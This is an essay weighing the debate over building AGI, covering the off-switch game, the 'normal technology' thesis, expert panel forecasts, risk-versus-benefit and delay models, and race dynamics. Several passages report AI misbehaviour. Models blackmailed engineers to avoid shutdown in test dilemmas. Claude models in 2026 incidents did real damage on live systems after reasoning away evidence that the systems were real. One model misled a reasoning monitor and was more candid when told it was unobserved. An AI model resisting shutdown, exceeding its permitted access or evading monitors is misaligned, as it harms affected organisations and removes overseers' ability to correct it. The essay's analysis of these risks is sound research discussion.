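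Mitchell and colleagues don't rule out building AGI, but they say people should always keep some control over it. Some philosophers think AGI would be fully autonomous by nature. If those philosophers are right, Mitchell and colleagues' position would imply that AGI shouldn't be built.

Mitchell and one of those colleagues, Avijit Ghosh, also coauthored the paper in which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask researchers to drop AGI as their field's goal, so the two papers are not entirely independent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say little about accidents and mainly expect bad science. If nobody agrees on what AGI is, nobody can refute a claim to have moved closer to it. Researchers can also put off deciding what a system is for by calling it "general", a habit they call "generality debt" because somebody has to do the work later. Meanwhile, a few companies with enormous computing resources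 set the goals for everyone else. Few people outside OpenAI and Microsoft would have chosen the goal those companies reportedly agreed on, which was that OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that a better definition might solve some of these problems. They still want to abandon the goal, because the term has become so loaded that people can attach any utopia or disaster to it when they want more money or power. But abandoning the term would not necessarily change what companies build, since a company could adopt a hundred specific goals and train a single model to meet them all.

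### Whether extinction is a distraction

Gebru thinks extinction forecasts do harm. She says that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, he called them minuscule compared with his own. She sees promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin", since both make AI companies seem all-important. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, describe Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on the existential threat of AI as part of his "descent into doomerism". AlgorithmWatch, in the more moderate *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that attention to AGI and superintelligence gets in the way of regulating the powerful models that already exist.

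Hinton's remark is good evidence that he ranks the risks differently from Gebru, but much weaker evidence that talk of extinction makes the public or governments care less about bias and exploitation. People can worry about both, as respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey did.

Present and future harms can also have the same causes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. A worker who loses a job to AI suffers harm today, and if enough people lose their incomes, the same process could end in disempowerment. Managing how quickly employers adopt AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs would help with both harms. Gebru and Yampolskiy both favour systems built for specific tasks, Gebru because they work better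 and people can test them, and Yampolskiy because he thinks a general superintelligence would destroy humanity.

The remedies aren't always the same, though. Christiano wants companies to guard their models and research more closely against theft, while people who fear concentrated power want outsiders to see more of what those companies are doing. Paying data workers properly would put right a serious injustice, but controlling a superintelligence is a separate problem. A reliable way to control one could also make its owners very hard to remove.

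## The case for moderate outcomes and the replies to it

Some researchers who expect AGI to turn out reasonably well doubt that anyone will build it for decades. Others, such as Barak, take very capable AI seriously but expect people to have many chances to get safety right. Faster progress undermines the first group's forecast, but Barak's view is compatible with a great deal of progress, provided that AI systems stay correctable and people learn from early failures.

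Moderates of both sorts tend to argue that people can switch off an AI that misbehaves, that society adopts new technology too slowly for a sudden disaster, and that broad panels of experts expect gradual change. Opponents of building AGI have a reply to each argument.

### Drives and the off switch

Yann LeCun, who puts P(doom) at effectively zero, is the best-known defender of the view that AI will remain a tool. He argues that people seek power because evolution shaped them to survive and compete, and that a machine will have no such drive unless somebody designs it in. One version of this view is that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) trace this version to a 2015 interview with Facebook's AI expert, a position LeCun held at the time.

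The standard reply is instrumental convergence, which Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the paper, sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a design without this problem. In their game, a robot considers an action worth some amount, U, to a person. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

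Suppose the robot's information implies a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. A rational person who knows the true value will allow the action if it is worth +10 and stop it if it is worth −20.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

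With a rational person, waiting is always at least as good as the alternatives. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible, while the best the robot can do alone is worth max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The person's decision is free information about U, and free information doesn't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

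Even a robot that was 99% sure the action was worth +10 would wait, because acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. This result is stronger than LeCun's claim because a robot designed this way has a reason to keep its off switch working, not just no reason to disable it.

The result no longer holds when the person makes mistakes and the robot is certain about U. If the robot is certain that U is +10, and the person wrongly stops it one time in ten, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth only 9, so the robot does better by the person's own standards if it ignores the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. Someone who fears superintelligence can reply that adults would be like toddlers compared with such a machine.

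The robot doesn't have to be completely certain for this to happen. Suppose it is 95% sure that the action is worth +10, with a 5% chance of −20, and that the person makes the wrong call one time in ten in either case. Acting is worth 8.5. Waiting is worth

0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45,

so the robot would just prefer to act. At the original odds of 60 to 40, by contrast, waiting would still be the best choice if the person were wrong 40% of the time. The more doubt a robot has, the more human error it will tolerate.

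Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C).

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large when the robot has a lot to learn and the person's decisions are informative. The second is the value that would be lost to being overruled if those decisions were random. For the robot that is certain of +10, σ² is zero and Δ is −10 × 0.1 = −1, which is the difference between 9 and 10. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell-curve assumption and finds that, for any beliefs and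 any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

The formula suggests that deference may not last. As a robot learns what people want, σ² shrinks, and the robot has less reason to wait. Designers could keep it artificially unsure, but a robot with too much doubt can't work out which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Companies that sell AI for complicated work would therefore lose the most usefulness by keeping it deferential.

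The person also has to know enough to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who don't see everything. In the earlier example with 60 to 40 odds, suppose the robot has learned that the action is worth +10 but can't convince the person. The person still expects it to be worth −2 on average, so they would stop it. Waiting is then worth 0 and acting is worth 10, even though the person is rational and the robot's only goal is to help. An AI that knew far more than its supervisors would often be in this position.

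MIRI's more basic objection is that the robot in the game already aims at what is best for the person, and MIRI thinks nobody knows how to train a superintelligence to have that aim. The game is a good answer to the claim that every capable agent must resist shutdown, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces cooperative agents.

### The incidents of 2026

Nobody writes a value for U into a language model, so real models' behavior is better evidence about them than the game is. In Anthropic's fictional dilemmas, models blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown, although no developer had programmed self-preservation into them. Taken literally, LeCun's claim is therefore wrong about those models.

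He could reply that the models picked up the behaviour from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines fighting to survive. On this account, self-preservation is a correctable defect that developers introduced by accident through their choice of data. Other data can reduce it, as Anthropic's training on ethical deliberation did.

Moderates have some better evidence from events outside the laboratory. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In each case a single model was working on its assigned task. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything or evade oversight, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the task. It then searched roughly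 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The models did real damage without appearing to seek power. Anthropic attributes the damage to biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that the systems were real, and to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task. Researchers reran parts of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

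This is uncomfortably close to the failure in the off-switch game. An agent that has reasoned its way to near-certainty has little to gain from checking with people, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned in 2016 that overconfident agents would be hard to correct. The comparison is loose because the instructions did say the exercise was a simulation. A person given the same instructions might also have been slow to doubt them, but most people would surely have asked someone.

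An off switch also requires someone who knows when to use it. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts afterwards. It did not find one incident from January 2026 until August. Its newer monitoring, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catches this behaviour. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

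The finding of no concealment covers four cases and excludes one well-known incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 in the follow-up to the worst of the four cases, it was, worryingly, more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, although it has given METR wide access to investigate independently.

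In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Barak's account predicts this sort of improvement. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this serious, so the developers learned about it from real damage. Archer (2026) denies in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that AI systems are going rogue, but still thinks they pose risks. That is a reasonable reading of these four cases, which are decent evidence that current models aren't plotting against people but give little reason to think that people would notice in time if a later model were.

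### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for moderate outcomes without relying on the off switch. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, a tendency they see in both utopian and dystopian forecasts.

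Their argument is mainly about how technology spreads. Factories could get electric power in the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came around the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around electric motors and managers had learned to run them. Similarly, an AI model could improve very quickly while hospitals, courts and banks took years to reorganise around it. If so, people would have time to find its faults in a few places before they relied on it everywhere.

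The "normal technology" thesis therefore doesn't depend on AI being weak. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some took this as support for the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these people might not have understood it.

By November 2026 the two were more explicit about what they accept. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to make measuring progress towards it the first item on the research agenda of their new nonprofit, STABL. This is a real shift in emphasis from the 2025 essay, which was presented as an alternative to the vision of AI as potential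 superintelligence, though the claim about slow adoption is unchanged.

The essay sorts opinions by whether people take AI's transformative potential seriously and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that limit its effects. Many chief executives of AI companies see the potential but neglect the bottlenecks, for instance when they predict a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's strongest critics do the same, because they treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. People at the opposite extreme see the bottlenecks clearly but want to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

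Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a new drug that takes ten years to reach patients, three for discovery and seven for trials. An AI that made discovery instantaneous would still leave a seven-year wait. They say the analysis should start here, because the next question is whether regulators can speed up the trials without making them less safe.

Opponents of AGI can accept all of this about drugs and still fear a takeover, because the most dangerous adoption may happen inside AI companies. These companies can use AI to do AI research without persuading a hospital or waiting for a regulator. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland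 and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted with their own view.

All the forecasters in that update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI.

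Bottlenecks exist in AI research too, but they may not slow it enough to matter. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at the old speed, and AI did the rest instantly, research would go ten times as fast. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on computing power and on how hard further improvements were to find.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that the remaining tenth may be the hardest part. AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but they see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". METR's estimate doesn't contradict this, because AI could double the speed of research by writing code and running experiments while people still chose the questions. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to choose the questions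 too. Repeating these tests a few more times with better models should show whether the gap is closing, and would be much more informative than more essays.

The two sides also want protection against different things. Kapoor and colleagues consider alignment one defence among many and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Resilience is an excellent defence against cyberattacks, fraud and faulty software, because people can recover from them. It would help against a takeover only if it stopped the AI before people permanently lost control. Someone who expects mostly recoverable harm therefore has good reason to put resilience first. MIRI has much less reason to do so, because it expects no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

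oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well explain some of its readership. It has no bearing on whether hospitals will adopt AI slowly.

### What the LEAP panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys experts about AI every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

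The experts mostly expect substantial but gradual change. Their forecasts were very similar across professions, including economists and people in the industry. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between professions (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

The most quoted result comes from the first wave, in the summer of 2025, when the panel read three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between them. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

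The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario matched reality best, not what chance each scenario had. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a critic pointed out that a forecast that Joe Biden would get 55% of the vote wouldn't mean he had a 55% chance of winning. The institute accepted the point and now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

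The correction matters because people with very different expectations could give the same answer. Suppose Chloe sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it "rapid", and thinks that otherwise none will. Dan is sure that progress will end up somewhere in the middle, and that 23% of the panel will call it "rapid". Both would answer 23%, but only Chloe thinks there is a real chance of a transformed world by 2030.

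If every respondent gave the average share of panelists they expected to pick the rapid scenario, the 23% can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will pick it. That probability mixes uncertainty about AI with disagreement about how to describe it. But some respondents may have given the most likely share instead of the average. Someone who saw a 51% chance that everyone would choose "rapid" and a 49% chance that nobody would could sensibly have answered either 51% or 100%.

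The slow scenario also assumes more progress than its name suggests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a world in which AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents who expected AI to stall had no better option than "slow", so the 28% includes both people who expected steady progress and people who expected hardly any.

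The panel's later question about AGI was more direct, though its answer is easy to misquote. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. If so, the median date was 2050. Multiplying the two gives

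0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so it would be wrong to say that the typical expert expects AGI by then. On this evidence, most of the panel are moderates who doubt that AGI is near.

Their forecasts of harm are less comforting than the word "moderate" suggests. In the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians:

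| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If the risk in the moderate scenario falls between the other two, the overall risk by 2100 is between 2% and 10% whatever the chance of rapid progress. The dispute over the 23% therefore matters more for forecasts of speed than of catastrophe. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 5% for extinction or something equally bad. These experts seem less worried, because their estimates are for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is much less severe and ought to be more likely.

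The tenth wave, in June and July, asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress was slow, and 500,000 if it was rapid. US life expectancy in 2100 would be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Rapid progress would also raise growth in advanced economies to 5% in 2050. At that rate an economy doubles in about 14 years, compared with 35 years at the recent rate of 2%. But the panel expected average global life satisfaction to stay nearly flat, at about 5.5 out of 10, however fast AI improved.

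These effects are large, but much less extreme than extinction or the end of disease. Even with AI in 2030 that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work, the median expert expected growth that some poorer countries have already achieved. An opponent could say that the panel hasn't taken its own scenario seriously. Machines that could do all work, including building more machines, might make the economy grow much faster than 5%, and could also be much harder to control than the 10% implies. The median expert did allow for faster growth, giving a one-in-ten chance that it would reach at least 10% a year.

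Opponents have another reply, based on the panel's own numbers. For someone convinced that progress will be rapid, only the right-hand column of the table is relevant. There, the typical LEAP expert gives a 10% chance that AI kills more than 800 million people this century and a roughly 25% chance that two more of today's eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040.

### How the moderate case looks after 2026

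The claim that AGI is far away has weakened the most. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. When LEAP's eighth survey wave opened in April 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts and superforecasters had been too cautious more generally.

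However, proofs and code are easy to check, so these successes are as consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' distinction as with a forecast of imminent AGI. LEAP's definition requires AI that outperforms most professionals in every office job, and plenty of that work has no answer a computer can verify. The doubters can still reasonably expect AGI to take a decade or more, but they have much less reason to be confident of it than they had in 2025.

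The argument of moderates who already expected very capable AI has lost less support. It never depended on slow progress in mathematics, and nothing in Anthropic's four cases suggests a model with ambitions of its own. But it does depend on people noticing dangerous behaviour and responding before it gets out of control, and the January incident went unnoticed until August, which is a bad sign.

Governments may move faster than the theory of slow institutions implies. The median LEAP expert gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count towards the forecast because both models had already been released.

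## Why researchers with similar forecasts disagree about building

Amodei and Hinton give almost the same estimates of the risk, but Amodei runs Anthropic, which is trying to build superintelligence, and Hinton wants its development prohibited for now. They must differ on something else, such as how much good AGI would do or what would happen if Anthropic stopped.

### Weighing the risk against the benefit

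Suppose that building AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. The catastrophe would cost *L*, and if it doesn't happen, people gain a benefit *B*. If not building counts as zero, then building is worth it on average when

(1 − p)B > pL, or B/L > p/(1 − p).

For building to break even in expectation at a 10% risk, the benefit has to be at least a ninth as large as the loss, since 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The benefit has to be at least a third as large at a 25% risk, and nine times as large at the 90% that MIRI's leaders give.

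Nothing might seem to be worth even a ninth of human extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, disagrees, at least if only people alive today count. They will all die of something anyway, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The loss is then 40 years and the benefit 1,360 years, a ratio of 34, so launching at once beats never launching as long as the risk is below

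34/35 ≈ 97%.

On these assumptions, even someone who shared MIRI's forecast would expect to live longer, on average, if companies launched superintelligence today than if nobody ever did. But the cutoff depends heavily on how much medicine extends life. If AGI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would fall to 33%.

Bostrom's calculation also counts only years of life. Someone who fears that people would survive but permanently lose control of their future has to add that to the loss. The calculation also gives the thousandth year the same weight as the next one, though Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

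### Risk aversion

The work of Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, centers on how much people dislike such gambles. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

Judging by what people will pay to avoid danger, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year means losing 1% of the value of life and gaining 10% of consumption, so it is worth doing until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

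That ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How quickly it rises depends on their risk aversion, which economists write as γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The ratio then goes from 6 to 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the risk of extinction builds up to

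1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%.

If γ is 2, there is a limit to how much wellbeing money can provide. The ratio reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%, so people should switch the AI off after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. Of two people who agree exactly on the danger and the growth but not on γ, one would accept eight times as much risk as the other. If the danger were 2% a year instead of 1%, both would refuse to run the AI.

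Jones's second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for each of three possible benefits.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
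| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Fairly cautious people wouldn't accept a 10% risk of extinction even for unlimited wealth, but they would accept a considerably higher risk for a longer life. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", whereas the value of extra money is capped. Longevity alone accounts for most of the 26.5% and 29% figures. He discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% annual chance of dying, so a lifetime is worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015 ≈ 67 years, and a person would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 50/67 ≈ 25% for that gain.

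Bostrom's 97% and Jones's 25 to 30% differ mainly because Bostrom's simple model assumes a much longer life is at stake and doesn't discount future years. Both Bostrom and Jones assume what superintelligence would do for medicine, so neither figure is evidence about that.

The same way of valuing life justifies spending a great deal on safety. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

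### Future generations and consent

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Jones finds that if those people count fully and AI's only benefit is wealth, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero, because an endless future would be lost.

Jones's result reverses if AI also halves the death rate. In one version that discounts the future very little, a risk of up to about 91% becomes acceptable, since every later generation would enjoy the longer lives too. But Jones compares using AI now with never using it, and without AI the death rate in his model never improves. If ordinary medicine or a safer AI could halve the death rate a century later, nearly all of those future generations would get the longer lives anyway. The 91% figure is therefore a poor argument for hurrying. Jones himself says it may be best to wait until the risk is lower.

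None of these calculations accounts for consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a company that builds superintelligence decides for eight billion people with different interests. Suppose AGI would add 20 years to everybody's life. A 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 20/80, or 25%. An 80-year-old with eight years left should accept up to 20/28, or 71%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off is a reason to go faster. Jones also expects poor people to be more willing to take the risk.

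An opponent can accept this arithmetic and still object that nobody has the right to impose a one-in-ten chance of death on the 20-year-old for the sake of the 80-year-old. One reply is that people who ban AGI also decide for others, including patients who would take the risk. Many people believe that killing someone is worse than failing to cure them, and if they are right, this favours the opponents.

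Requiring everyone's agreement would block almost any large technology. The 2025 statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" is weaker, and a democracy could meet it.

### What a delay would cost

Most opponents of building would accept superintelligence later if it were safe enough, so the practical question is often how long to wait. Suppose that ten years' delay would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, and that AGI would end all deaths if it went well. About 0.75% of people die each year, so the delay costs people now alive roughly 7.5 percentage points and saves them 10. More exactly, 80% of them survive on average if the launch happens now, and after ten years the figure is

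0.925 × 0.9 ≈ 0.83.

Waiting wins narrowly. If the delay cut the risk only to 15%, waiting would narrowly lose.

Bostrom works out the best delay in general. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The number of years to wait is

t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Very slow safety research usually favours an early launch, because waiting achieves little. Very fast research does too, because the risk soon becomes small. The longest waits come in between.

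Bostrom's answers depend on a questionable death rate. To match an average of 40 years of remaining life, he assumes that 1/40 of people, or 2.5%, die every year. More than a fifth of the population would then die within ten years. But most people die old, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The middle column below comes from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assumes a risk that falls by 10% a year. The last column uses 0.75% in the same formula.

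| Risk if launched today | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 25 years |

The longer waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the more realistic death rate lengthens the delay from months to about a decade for someone who starts at 20%, a figure within the range that Hinton and Amodei give. Bostrom's other adjustments matter less in that case. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens his eight months to 2.6 years, and also assuming that life after AGI is twice as good removes the wait.

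The best delay before launching AGI is much longer if the aim is to protect humanity's whole future rather than people now alive, because the species doesn't die of old age. Suppose that other dangers, such as nuclear war, carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that the AI risk starts at 20% and halves every ten years. The best time to launch is then after 38 years, when the AI risk has fallen to about 1.4%. For people now alive, with an annual death rate of 0.75%, it is after about ten years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise concludes that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors should accept more.

 

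That difference means that sharing safety techniques may not always reduce the danger to humanity, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. A developer who cares mainly about their own survival may respond by launching sooner.

Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so he thinks a pause of months or a few years would achieve most at that point. He also warns that a pause could backfire by coming too early and discrediting later ones, pushing the work into military programmes, or letting chips and algorithms improve until progress resumes with a dangerous jump.

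Bostrom's advice depends on a developer being able to pause and study a highly capable system before going further. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a system capable enough to be worth studying may already be too dangerous to study. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which leaves little time for a voluntary pause. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. Haggstrom was 58 when he wrote this, so he had more to gain from a cure for ageing than most people, but he was more worried that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

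### If others will build it anyway

A company that expects its rivals to build AGI can't prevent the risk by refusing. It has to ask who will build AGI, and how carefully. Suppose that a rival would build it with a 25% risk of catastrophe. A more careful company could do it with a 15% risk and has an even chance of getting there first. If it joins in, the overall risk falls to

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 25% = 20%.

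But a new competitor also gives everyone a reason to hurry. If hurrying adds six percentage points to both companies' risks, the total is 26%, and the careful company has made things slightly worse. "They would build it anyway" is a good defence only if the person making it has considered the risk added by hurrying.

People often call the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Whether it is one depends on the forecast. For example, two countries might value winning at 10, losing at −10, a catastrophe at −100, and mutual restraint at 5, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if one country races and 25% if both do. The table shows the average value of each choice to one of them.

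| Its choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −28 |
| Race | −12 | −25 |

Each country should race if it expects the other to, but neither gains by racing if the other holds back, so the obstacle to mutual restraint is a lack of trust. If the risks were 2% and 2.5%, racing alone would be worth 7.8, more than the 5 from mutual restraint, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who believe the risk is 20% therefore have much better prospects for a deal than leaders who believe it is 2%, as long as each side can check what the other is doing.

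*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. It argues that racing raises several risks, may bring smaller rewards than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race. Others doubt that countries could ever agree. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

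### Models of the race

Companies may race even when they expect the result to be bad for them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. When there are more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, and doom becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

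Dziuda argues in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win. This is the case in the right-hand column of the table above, where racing is bad but holding back is worse. The argument may also explain why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building, since a rule that binds every company would let them slow down without losing to a competitor.

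In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because it appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. The logic is straightforward if one company's choice has no effect on the danger, since a 20% risk that exists either way is no reason to choose one option over the other. The argument is less convincing for a leading company, whose decision to join or leave could change the risk a great deal.

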